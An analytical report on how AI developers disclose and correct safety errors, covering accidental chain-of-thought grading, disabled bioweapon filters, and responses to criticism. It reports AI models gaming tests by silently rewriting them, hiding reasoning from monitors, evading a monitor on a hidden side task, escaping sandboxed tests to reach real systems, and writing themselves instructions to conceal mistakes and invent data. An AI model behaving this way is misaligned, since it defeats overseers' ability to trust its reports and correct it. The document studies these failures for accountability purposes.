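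Anthropic was criticised despite its openness about its pause commitment. On 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". TNW reported that the signers, who included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers, who had counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November, also cited the withdrawn commitment. Anthropic's main answer is already in its policy, where the company argues that careful developers should not stop alone.

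The statement was about Anthropic's conduct as a whole, so the withdrawal was only part of the case against it. Still, other companies might unfortunately conclude that announcing a change draws more criticism than leaving it out. OpenAI left a smaller change off its list, and the complaints came mostly from people who read safety policies closely. Anthropic announced a big change, which gave its critics a date and a quotation to cite. Critics who want companies to withdraw promises openly should object to the decision but still give the company credit for announcing it.

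### What a good entry contains

A useful entry includes the old text, the new text, the reason for the change, who found the problem, and whether any conclusion changes. Few of the changes above come with more than three of these five details.

| Change | Old text | New text | Reason | Who found it | Effect on conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, token budget | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
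| Fable 5, risk level | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Mythos Preview, Eleos findings | No | In the card | Yes | No | No |
| Astra card, HealthBench scores | No | In the card | Briefly | No | No |
| Astra launch page, scores | No | On the page | Only to the press | No | No |
| Anthropic's weapons threshold | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not applicable | Yes |

Including the old text in the entry lets people who relied on it see what they got wrong. If a number changed, the entry should give both the old and new values. If a long passage changed, it can link to the earlier version. The reason for the change should be specific enough for readers to look for the same fault elsewhere. For example, "we ran the test with the wrong answer-length limit" would let another laboratory check its own results, while "misconfiguration" would be of very little help.

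Companies most often leave out who found the error, and none of Anthropic's 19 entries names the finder. This detail would best show how errors come to light. If staff find nearly all of them, the company is probably checking its work, but if customers and journalists find most of them, it probably isn't checking enough. Crediting finders would also give outsiders a reason to report errors privately before publicising them. The company can write "an outside researcher" if the person prefers not to be named.

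The effect on conclusions takes the most work, because someone has to go back to the risk rating and the release decision and ask whether they still hold. Even "no conclusion changes" is informative, since it commits the company to a judgement that outsiders can dispute. For the invented model whose refusal rate fell from 98% to 89%, a complete entry might read:

"12 May. We reported that the model refused 98% of 500 requests for help making a nerve agent. The correct figure is 89%. Our scoring program counted blank answers as refusals. A customer who repeated the test told us about the error on 3 May. The model refuses fewer of these requests than its predecessor (95%), not more, and we have raised our rating of the risk of misuse from low to moderate. We have added a filter and are keeping the model on sale. The 12 April version remains available here."

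## Disclosing serious mistakes in training and testing

A mistake in training or testing can undermine a company's claims about several models at once, so it needs more than the changelog entry that would be enough for a wrong chart label. Between October 2025 and October 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all reported versions of the same mistake, in which the software that scored a model during training could read the model's chain of thought. Because the three errors were so similar, it is easier to compare how each company finds, discloses and follows up on a mistake.

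### How grading can teach a model to hide its reasoning

Much of a model's later training uses reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a grader (a program or another model) scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers who want to monitor the chain of thought try to show the grader only the model's actions and final answer.

Suppose a model has to repair a program so that it passes a set of tests. In one attempt, the model writes that it can't find the fault, so it will rewrite the tests, then does. In another, it rewrites the tests without mentioning it. In a third, it tries honestly and fails. A grader that checks only the results might give both cheating attempts 10 points and the honest one 3. That rewards cheating, but the score doesn't depend on what the model wrote, so overseers who read the reasoning can still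 catch it.

If the grader can also read the reasoning, it may detect the confession and give the first attempt 0. An attempt that cheats without saying so still gets 10, so training now favours silent cheating. This can happen even if nobody intends it and the model has no plan to deceive anyone.

In 2025, OpenAI reported that a monitor with access to a model's reasoning was very good at flagging attempts to subvert the tests in programming tasks. But training the model directly to avoid bad thoughts did not remove all the misbehaviour and could make the model hide its intent, according to the passage that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *The Most Forbidden Technique*. OpenAI therefore advised against putting strong pressure of this kind on the reasoning of the most advanced models.

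Google has since measured the effect in an accident of its own. Dragan and Popa (2026) explain in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to a model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. Signs of cheating in its solutions rose by 26%, while words about cheating in its reasoning became 61% less frequent. An overseer tracking only those words would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half.

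In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned its shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. The penalty therefore probably caused the silence, although Google's evidence comes from a small run and larger models may respond differently.

The same effect can weaken claims that a company has already published. If a company reports that it read a model's reasoning and found no sign of a hidden aim, that is reassuring only if the model would have written such an aim down. Reading more of the reasoning cannot show whether it would have, because the reasoning is the evidence in doubt. But the effect may be tiny, since a grader that can see the reasoning may mostly ignore it, so somebody has to estimate it for each model.

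### Anthropic's three disclosures

The earliest known case concerned Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. Its reasoning had been visible to the graders, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear to its staff whether they should avoid this. The miscommunication surfaced through questions from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Anthropic (2025) published its pilot risk report on the model that October. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* credits both organisations with clearing the matter up. (Redwood is a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, and "CoT" stands for chain of thought.)

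The next case was a technical error in the training of Opus 4.6. It exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes (attempts at a task), mostly near the end of training. Anthropic noticed this one itself and reported it in the model's system card.

It missed a much larger error in the same model. In its April 2026 risk update for Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that the grading code had access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes. The affected tasks were operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The fault also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, which were already on sale.

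Anthropic wrote that it did not know whether the error had significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thought it might have affected the model's ability to keep secrets. In one test, a model must complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. Among attempts with long reasoning, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to 3.8% for Mythos Preview. The error may have contributed, but Mythos Preview was also far more capable than its predecessors.

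The company judged that this and other errors posed no significant safety risk at the model's level of ability. Although the company argues in the document that the current risk is very low, it was unusually blunt about the errors, writing that they reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models".

The April disclosure also affects earlier safety arguments. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) argues that there was little significant contamination, meaning that training had not spoiled the alignment tests. In April, Anthropic listed supervising the chain of thought among the practices that could distort such tests. The February argument therefore needed at least a qualification, but probably no more than that, because, as Redwood Research notes, Anthropic's risk reports do not rely much on readable reasoning.

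Redwood was more worried about the company's procedures. It argued that checking 100 random examples of what the grader saw would probably have exposed the problem, provided the person checking knew to look for it. If 8% of episodes are affected, a random sample of 100 has an over 99.9% chance of including at least one affected episode. For the smaller Opus 4.6 error, the chance is at most 1%. An automated check would catch more. It would alter the reasoning, leave the rest of the attempt unchanged, and test whether the score changes.

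Redwood estimated that a few hours' work would have exposed the larger error and a couple of weeks' would have produced a fairly reliable process for preventing it. These are guesses by outsiders, but even ten times as much work would have cost little compared with training these models.

### OpenAI's scan and Redwood's review

In the same article, Redwood applauded OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" in protecting its models' reasoning from this kind of training. There was some evidence for this, since OpenAI's models often wrote openly about their intention to misbehave. But in May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its graders had also read the reasoning of several models in the GPT-5 series. It had built an automated system to detect the problem and used it to scan past training runs. Until then, OpenAI had looked more careful than Anthropic partly because Anthropic had already reported its own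 mistakes.

The discovery contradicted a recent claim. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.4 Thinking, whose *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) is dated 5 March, it cited its "ongoing commitment" not to apply optimisation pressure directly to the chain of thought. But the faulty grader had already scored 1.5% of that model's attempts. A reader in March would reasonably have thought that OpenAI was keeping the commitment, so the May post was in substance a correction.

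In another post, OpenAI says it aims to avoid "strong" pressure on the reasoning. A grader that saw 1.5% of attempts might be consistent with that aim. The weaker wording is easier to defend but gives readers less to check.

OpenAI sent Redwood an early draft of its analysis, arguing that the error had probably done little harm. It had found that letting graders see the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on their scores, and that its monitorability score, a measure of how much an overseer can learn from the reasoning, had stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the monitorability score, but it did not repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

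Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed. The reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern that the news would otherwise have added about deploying these models. For example, if the news alone had raised someone's estimate of a risk from 1% to 2%, OpenAI's evidence would bring it down to 1.2%.

The remaining concern was rare effects. Suppose that in 0.1% of the affected attempts, the model writes that it wants power, and the grader lowers its score only for those attempts. The model could learn to stop mentioning that goal without otherwise changing its reasoning, so the monitorability score would not change. This would involve only about one attempt in 67,000. (The review gives a share ten times too high here, but the error does not affect its later estimate.) OpenAI staff told Redwood that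 they thought this was unlikely but could not share their reasons.

Even this little pressure could matter if the total amount of training was large enough. Redwood supposed that the run might have used ten trillion tokens. If seeing the reasoning changed the grader's score in 1% of the affected attempts, the pressure would have applied to about 1.5 billion tokens. Redwood thought this could be more than in almost all the published research on how quickly training damages monitorability. OpenAI's measurements could not rule out a 1% effect, because graders that never see the reasoning might disagree 3% of the time just from slight differences in their instructions.

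OpenAI knows how much training it did, but left the figure out of the post because it is commercially sensitive. Redwood called the figure the most important fact missing from the post.

OpenAI had also tested how much grading it takes to change a model's reasoning. All but one of these experiments exposed more attempts to the grader than the training of any affected released model did. Redwood found the experiments compelling for the properties OpenAI had measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, but thought a rare admission of a bad motive might disappear with less grading. It estimated a roughly 3% chance that the error had suppressed something like that. Even if it had, Redwood expected the reasoning to reveal most attempts to do damage, and the main loss to be evidence about the model's motives.

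The review also improved the disclosure. Redwood at first struggled to assess key claims because OpenAI had left out crucial information, but OpenAI then edited the post to answer all of Redwood's most important questions. How convincing the post is still depends on how much readers trust OpenAI. Redwood found the post very reasonable if given the benefit of the doubt, but "absolutely not convincing" if OpenAI was assumed to have selected evidence to reassure people.

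OpenAI chose who saw the draft, and Redwood said it would like to do more reviews of this kind, so Redwood had some reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. Redwood still published detailed doubts and said which figure was missing, which makes its broadly favourable verdict more credible.

Redwood also warned against focusing too much on this error. Companies train new models partly on text from older ones, so a new model can inherit habits of leaving things out. Training that grades only final answers can also change a model's reasoning. So a company could fix every faulty grader and still have a model whose reasoning is hard to monitor.

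### How the three companies compare

Anthropic and OpenAI found the fault in models that customers could use. Google described its case as "not part of any production model", so it had less to lose by disclosing it. Dragan and Popa present the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. That policy is reassuring, but OpenAI broke a similar one without noticing. An automated scan of the training runs behind Gemini, with published results, would be much better evidence that Google follows its policy.

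Cheng also points out that Gemini models are better than OpenAI's at controlling what appears in their reasoning, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on this than any other current model. Accidental grading could produce this ability, but many other features of training could too, so the scores do not show that Google made the same mistake in production.

| | Anthropic, 8% error | Anthropic, Opus 4 | OpenAI, GPT-5 series | Google, small run |
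|---|---|---|---|---|
| How it came to light | Not explained in Anthropic's description of the error | METR's questions | Automated scan of past training | Google analysed an existing run |
| Delay from release to disclosure | None for Mythos Preview; about two months for Opus 4.6 | About five months | About two months for GPT-5.4 Thinking | No released model involved |
| Where the company disclosed it | Risk update for Mythos Preview | Pilot risk report | Blog post | Safety report for Gemini 4 Argon |
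| Earlier claims affected | February's argument about contamination; evidence from the reasoning of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | Evidence from Opus 4's reasoning | The "ongoing commitment" of March | None known |
| Earlier claims amended | New facts in the April update; no note on the older documents known | Clarified in the pilot report | New facts in the May post; no note on the March claim known | Not applicable |
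| Who checked the analysis | Anthropic planned internal and external review; Redwood commented after publication | METR | Redwood, before publication | No outside check known |

The delays in the table run from each model's release, because the dates on which the companies discovered the errors are not public.

OpenAI has added monitorability results to some older system cards, including the one for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Those results help readers judge the model, but readers would not learn from them that the March claim was wrong.

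### Contractor chats without biological-weapons filters

Anthropic's most serious mistake in this period may have been in its safeguards. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's biological-weapons filters did not cover the platforms on which contractors rate and test its models from May 2025 to April 2026. Outside vendors had vetted the roughly 50,000 people with access, but many of those vendors had no screening that could have stopped someone seeking a known kind of chemical or biological weapon.

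A setting meant only for internal use had turned off the blocking. It had also turned off the logging, so nobody received a warning when a contractor sent a dangerous request. To investigate, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to search every message people sent during the affected months. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from deliberate attempts to test the model's limits, which left 62 others.

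Staff read those 62 conversations and 30 of the deliberate tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of the conversations could have served harmless or harmful purposes. This makes serious harm unlikely, provided the automated search did not miss many dangerous conversations. But the February risk report had not considered these platforms, and Anthropic concluded that other unknown gaps were more likely than it had thought. It therefore raised its February risk rating for known weapons from very low to low, a change that ai.rud.is called "quiet".

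Outsiders also helped expose a separate problem on the same platforms. After a tip in April 2026, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. One of those models, Mythos Preview, was exposed for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it, but without the tip it might have taken much longer to notice.

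Anthropic published a review of the August report by one of its own models, Claude Mythos 5. It gave the model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or omitted anything, or redacted too much. In a review that took 24 minutes, the model called the draft candid and largely faithful, but criticised one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It added that a system for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and that some tests had leaked into the training data. It also objected that Anthropic had completely redacted one of the incidents most informative about the model's alignment, when it could have published a less detailed account.

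Anthropic called the criticisms fair and wrote that, with more time, it would have been worth saying more about the first two, but it published the report anyway. OpenAI handled Redwood's questions better because it put the answers in the post itself, whereas anyone who reads only the criticised section of Anthropic's report still gets the more reassuring account.

A Claude model is not an independent reviewer of Anthropic, and the review acknowledged this conflict of interest. Training could have made the model too gentle towards the company, or inclined to produce a few criticisms whatever it read. But it had access that outsiders rarely get, and its complaints are specific enough for a human reviewer with the same access to check.

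The public reaction suggests that candour earns some credit, at least from people who read the whole report. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the report had moderately improved his overall view, if Anthropic was not leaving out the worst. He had expected mistakes at least as bad, but had not expected the company to disclose them all. Many more people will have seen only headlines about bioweapon filters, and they may well trust the company less now.

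### Tests with an unintended internet connection

In July 2026, Anthropic discovered a different mistake because a rival had disclosed one. On 21 July, OpenAI reported that several of its models had escaped from an isolated cybersecurity test and reached Hugging Face's systems. In response, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar cases.

On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had reached the open internet and gained access to real organisations' systems. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic encouraged other laboratories to do similar reviews and promised to update its post if the details changed.

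The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a much wider search, covering about 481 million transcripts, raised the count of incidents to four. The fourth incident dated from January, but Anthropic did not find it until August. The first count was an honest result of a narrower search, and Anthropic said how many runs it had searched, so readers could see how much it might have missed.

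### OpenAI's rules for reporting unexpected behaviour

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI announced a standing procedure for disclosing misalignment, its term for models acting against human values or safety goals. The company said its previous disclosures had been too ad hoc, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Hid Mistakes And Used Credentials Without Permission* (2026). *Not solved* (Constantin, 2026) quotes its argument that decisions about AI should draw on evidence that people outside the companies developing it "can examine for themselves".

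Any employee can flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams then place it on one of three tracks, as Fried and Sabin report:

| Track | When OpenAI will publish |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Within six business days |
| Minor investigation | Within 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Later, with no fixed deadline; generally for complex cases involving other organisations |

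Security, legal or responsible-disclosure obligations can delay the release of details. An employee who thinks the company should disclose a case can appeal to senior leadership if others disagree. OpenAI says it will favour disclosure even when it isn't sure how much an incident matters. This should help staff who hesitate because they are unsure.

The deadlines are short compared with past practice. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* says the first six reports cover behaviour observed in the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to October 2025, about 11 months before publication. Both could be right if OpenAI took several months to notice the incident. If each report gave the dates when the behaviour occurred, when an employee flagged it and when the team assigned it to a track, outsiders could check whether OpenAI was meeting its deadlines.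 Without those dates, OpenAI could take a long time to decide that a case was ready and still meet the six-day limit.

The procedure is also limited to what models do, so it leaves out many of the mistakes that companies make. It clearly covers a model that hides an error in its work. It might not apply when a grader can read the model's reasoning or someone has switched off a filter, because the model may not have done anything unexpected, but these mistakes can also make published safety claims false. OpenAI could include them by letting employees use the same procedure to flag errors in system cards and other claims.

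The first six cases all involved unreleased models or training runs, but at least one is relevant to a product. While OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol, which it later released, the model wrote itself instructions to hide mistakes and invent missing data. A link to the incident from Sol's system card would help customers find out whether the released version still does this.

The procedure is voluntary, though some American states have begun to require reports of the most serious incidents. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the industry had no common framework with explicit disclosure standards, and hoped OpenAI's procedure would help shape one. Staff can escalate a disagreement, but the company's leaders make the final decision.

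### Whether one disclosure led to the next

The July incidents are the best evidence that one company's disclosure can lead to another's. Anthropic had not known about its problem until it searched, and it said OpenAI's announcement had prompted the search. OpenAI's report gave Anthropic's engineers something specific to search for, and Anthropic would have looked careless if someone else had found the same fault later. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned, however, that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern.

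The evidence for accidental grading is weaker. Anthropic disclosed its large error in April 2026, followed by OpenAI in May and Google in October. OpenAI may have started its scan because of Anthropic's disclosure, but it could equally have been building the scanning system for months already. Google included its case in a long report on a new model, so the launch date is enough to explain the timing.

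Still, Anthropic's disclosure probably made OpenAI's easier, because customers were less likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic over a mistake that Anthropic had made on a larger scale. Redwood's praise may have added some pressure, since staff who knew about the fault would have known that outsiders were relying on a false impression.

One company's disclosure doesn't always lead others to disclose quickly. Anthropic said it had published its filters' failures partly so that other developers would check for the same gaps. Soon after the August report came out, The Next Web noted that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. A thorough search would have taken longer than that, and a rival that searched and found no gap might not have said so. Companies could make it much easier to tell whether one disclosure prompts other searches by publishing when they began each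 search, what prompted it and how much they checked, even if they found nothing.

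## Answering outside criticism

Outsiders who find a fault in a safety claim can publish it or write to the company, but they can't make the company reply. How a company treats them is useful evidence of how willing it is to correct itself, because other people can check when the criticism appeared and whether it was right.

### Five kinds of reply

Suppose a researcher repeats the invented nerve-agent test and tells the company that its model refuses 89% of the requests, not 98%. The company can fix the figure and credit the researcher, or fix it without credit, which leaves readers unsure whether the researcher or an internal check prompted the change. It can rebut the criticism with evidence, for example by publishing the scored answers and showing that the researcher tested an older version of the model. It can also deny the criticism, insisting on 98% without giving outsiders any way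 to check, or ignore the message.

A denial may be true, but unlike a rebuttal, it gives outsiders nothing they could use to discover that the company was wrong.

Companies often mix these replies, so it helps to consider each point of a criticism separately. OpenAI, for instance, edited its post on accidental grading to answer Redwood's main questions but kept the amount of training secret.

### How to log a criticism

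Each entry in a record of how companies respond to criticism needs the exact wording of the claim, a saved copy and the date of publication. It also needs the criticism, its author and evidence, the company's first reply, and any change to the claim, with dates for the criticism, reply and change. The record keeper should also judge whether the critic was right, ideally before reading the reply. Otherwise a company that stands by a sound claim looks as stubborn as one that won't fix a false claim.

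The starting date can change a company's measured response time a lot. If a researcher emails the company on 1 May, hears nothing, posts the finding on 20 May and sees a correction on 21 May, the company took one day from the post but 20 days from the email. The record should include both dates, because a company that acts only after the post may be responding to publicity.

If a company hasn't replied, the entry should be marked "open" with the number of days so far. "Ignored" is fair only if the company clearly received the criticism and had reasonable time to answer, say 30 days. Leaving open cases out of the figures would make slow companies look faster than they are. Suppose a company fixed three errors after 2, 8 and 20 days, and has left two others uncorrected for 200 and 300 days. The three fixes took 10 days on average, but the median for all five errors is 20 days, and two of the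 five remain.

### Reversed labels in the Mythos Preview card

In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic captioned one chart "Dishonesty rate" and another "Hallucination rate". A reader pointed out online that Mythos Preview had the highest bars on both, including 80.0% for dishonesty, although the surrounding text suggested it was the most honest model. The reader had asked an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, to look for problems in the card's plots, and it flagged the dishonesty chart first.

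For that chart, Anthropic asked models about invented concepts both directly ("Does X exist?") and with questions that assumed the concept was real ("How is X typically applied?"). Anthropic counted a model as dishonest if it rejected the concept when asked directly but treated it as real when answering the other question. Anthropic wrote below the chart that Mythos Preview was the most consistent model, which makes no sense if the model was dishonest 80% of the time.

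The numbers in the other chart make the mistake even clearer. Anthropic gave models 500 prompts that required a missing tool, such as a way to run code, and 500 that lacked necessary context, such as a promised attachment. The web summary *Honesty & Hallucinations* gives the missing-tool scores as 84.8% for Mythos Preview and 26.0% for Opus 4.6, and treats them as the share of prompts on which the model did not hallucinate. On that reading, the hallucination rates were 15.2% and 74.0%. These rates fit Anthropic's statements that Mythos Preview had the lowest hallucination rate, and that the rate for Opus 4.6 was unusually high because staff had picked prompts on which that model tended to hallucinate. Both statements contradict the caption, so the reader was almost certainly right.

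Anthropic did not list a fix to these charts among its 8 April changes, but the reader's page numbers match the 8 April version, so the criticism probably came later. Anthropic reportedly made more corrections on 14 April, but it isn't clear whether they covered the charts or whether anyone at Anthropic saw the reader's post.

The error made the model look worse than it was, and fixing it would take a few minutes. If the captions are still wrong, Anthropic is much more likely to have missed the criticism than to have resisted it.

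### The hidden safeguard in Fable 5

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, its launch post named three areas covered by the model's new classifiers: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train another). Anthropic said that a weaker model, Opus 4.8, would handle requests in these areas and that "users will be informed whenever this occurs". *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay written the next day, points out that the post omitted a fourth area, the development of advanced language models.

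Anthropic did describe that safeguard in the 319-page system card. Fable would still answer the affected requests, but Anthropic would make it less effective without telling the user. The company might alter the prompt, adjust the model's internal activity or use a small amount of extra training. A user who got a poor answer could not have known whether the safeguard was the cause.

Willison credits Jonathon Ready with drawing attention to the passage. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports a backlash within hours of the launch. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's project to build an AI scientist, was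 also among the critics.

Critics objected mainly to the restriction and the secrecy. The essay's strongest argument against secrecy concerns false positives, the harmless requests that a classifier blocks by mistake. Users' complaints about visible false positives have helped Anthropic make its filters more accurate, but users can't report the ones hidden from them. The author's friends in safety research could not tell whether their work would trigger the safeguard, so they were reluctant to use Fable at all.

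There was also a reasonable argument for secrecy. An attacker who can see each block can keep rewording a request until it gets through. Anthropic made a similar point in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), saying that visible safeguards have to withstand probing, which takes time to get right, while hidden ones could be narrower and ready sooner. But the essay questioned why, if hidden safeguards are harder to defeat, Anthropic did not use them for cyberattacks, where misuse seems more dangerous.

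By 10 June Anthropic had apologised, telling Goldman that "we made the wrong tradeoff", and promised to make the safeguard visible. It published the revised system card on 11 June. The company warned that users might see more false positives with this change. In the revised card, Anthropic explained that it had put robustness and coverage first to launch Fable sooner and would work on precision later. A commenter on the essay soon reported that Fable had switched to Opus while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper.

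After criticism, Anthropic stopped hiding the restriction but kept it in place. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category. Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group Fast AI, had objected that Anthropic could use its best model for advanced AI research while hampering others, and that objection still applies when the safeguard is visible. The apology also didn't mention the launch post, where Anthropic had come closest to making a misleading safety claim. A response record should therefore have separate entries for the secrecy, the restriction and the launch post, with only the secrecy marked as fixed.

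Some critics overstated their case. Neyshabur suggested that Fable would become "a bit dumber" at the AI side of Alzheimer's research, but Anthropic had described a much narrower target and expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic could have rebutted this by publishing how the classifier handled a sample of medical research requests, but outsiders had only the company's estimate, and its filters had been oversensitive before.

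### Missing model cards at Google and xAI

In the Google case, the disputed claim was a promise about the company's own conduct. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, recount that Google and other companies pledged at the White House in July 2023 to publish a report on every major public model more powerful than the best then available. The reports were to include safety test results. Google made related promises to the G7 countries that October and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

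Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, while advertising the model's lead on common benchmarks. On 2 April, a spokesperson told the reporters Nolan and Kahn that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later there was still no card, and the two published their article about the apparent breach.

*Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reports that Google released a six-page model card about three weeks after launching Gemini 2.5 Pro, and called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate". Google promised a longer technical report for the final version, and published that report in June. Kevin Bankston, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, called the card "meager" because it lacked important results, such as those from attempts to trick the model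 into giving instructions for biological weapons. He thought Google might not have finished its safety tests, or might have decided to withhold the results until the full release.

The first possibility would be more serious, because Google had described testing before the launch. A dated list of tests would have shown which explanation was right. Google was already offering Gemini 2.5 Pro widely to American college students, so it would be a weak defence to say that the model was only a preview and the full report wasn't due yet. The spokesperson also didn't answer questions about whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model.

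The effect of the criticism is hard to judge. Google had said the report was forthcoming before the first article appeared, so it might have published the same card on the same day without the criticism. The case is best described as a late fix for the missing card, along with a denial that Google had broken a promise.

xAI took longer over a similar omission. It launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a model card, and safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it publicly within about a week. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested for dangerous abilities, but outsiders had no results to examine. xAI's card is dated 20 August, six weeks after the launch.

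OpenAI also fell behind. Nolan and Kahn note that it published the card for its Deep Research tool weeks after the tool's release. OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model.

### Meta's denial over Llama 4

On 5 April 2025, Meta announced that an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model ranked near the top of LMArena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Outside researchers noticed that this version differed from the one people could download. LMArena's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. The downloadable version later ranked far lower.

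An anonymous online post made the more serious accusation that Meta had trained Llama 4 on test questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's work on generative AI, denied this within days of the launch. The following January, Yann LeCun told the Financial Times that the results had been "fudged" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

LeCun's account is compatible with the denial, although it seems to contradict it. A company can enter a different version of its model in each contest without training any of them on the test questions. LeCun supports the complaint about the special version but does not confirm the anonymous accusation. He was not in charge of the Llama 4 team, and he had recently left Meta to start another company.

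Of these cases, this one comes closest to the critic being wrong and the company being right. But Meta did not publish evidence, such as a search of its training data for the test questions, so its reply is a denial rather than a rebuttal. Kahn and Nolan mention that AI safety experts also criticised the Llama 4 model card, which was about as short as Google's.

### A wrong figure in a report on cyber-espionage

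Anthropic announced on 13 November 2025 that hackers it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, with the AI doing 80 to 90% of the work. It wrote that Claude made thousands of requests per second at the peak of the attack. The next day, it corrected this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second, in a dated note on the post that also gave the old wording.

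The original rate was probably hundreds of times too high. The error mattered because Anthropic had cited the speed as something human hackers could not match. Several requests per second is faster than a person can work by hand but slower than ordinary scanning software, so the corrected speed is much weaker evidence that the attack was new. Anthropic did not say who noticed the error. A critic may have prompted the correction, or an employee may have compared the post with the full report.

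Security researchers' broader complaint was that Anthropic's report included no indicators of compromise, the technical traces (such as internet addresses) that let others check whether the same attackers have reached them. Companies that report an attack usually publish these. Without them, outsiders could not test Anthropic's account or use it to search their own systems. Anthropic had alerted the authorities and the victims it identified, and publishing some traces might have helped the attackers. It corrected the one wrong number, but it is not known to have released any traces later, which left the main criticism unanswered.

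### What predicts a response

The table counts days from the first known public criticism, except for the espionage report, where the count starts at publication.

| Claim | Criticism | Reply | Change | Days to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview: captions for dishonesty and hallucination | Labels reversed | None known | None confirmed | Open |
| Fable 5: users will know when a safeguard acts | A fourth safeguard is hidden | Apology | Safeguard made visible; restriction kept | About 2 |
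| Google: reports with major models | No card for Gemini 2.5 Pro | "Forthcoming", then denial of a breach | Six-page card | About 14 |
| Meta: Llama 4's scores | Special version; training on test questions | Denial of the second point | None known | Open |
| Anthropic: speed of an AI-run attack | Figure wrong; no technical traces | Dated note on the figure | Figure corrected; no traces known | 1 for the figure |
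| xAI: Grok 4 released without a card | No safety results | An adviser said the company had run tests | Card published | About 35 |

Companies seem more likely to act when critics can easily prove their point. Anyone could see that Google and xAI had not published a card, and Fable's critics only had to quote Anthropic. Meta could deny training on test questions at little risk, because outsiders can't search its training data. But easy proof doesn't guarantee a quick fix. Anthropic has not visibly answered the criticism about the reversed captions, an error about as easy to prove as any.

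Publicity may explain the difference. The same company took two days to change a safeguard that had angered well-known researchers and paying customers. It had also confidentially filed to sell shares just over a week before the launch. A post about two chart captions put no such pressure on it. If companies mostly answer criticism that spreads, critics will learn to seek publicity, and people who report errors privately will be less likely to get an answer than those who post accusations. A company could avoid this by publishing an address for reporting errors and promising an answer within, say, ten days.

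Companies seem to concede more when a fix is easier to make. Anthropic accepted some extra false positives to make its safeguard visible but would not give up the restriction. It corrected one number in the espionage report, which was much easier than releasing technical evidence. Google produced six pages first and left the detailed results for later. In each case the company did the easier part of what critics had asked for, so recording only whether anything changed would give it too much credit.

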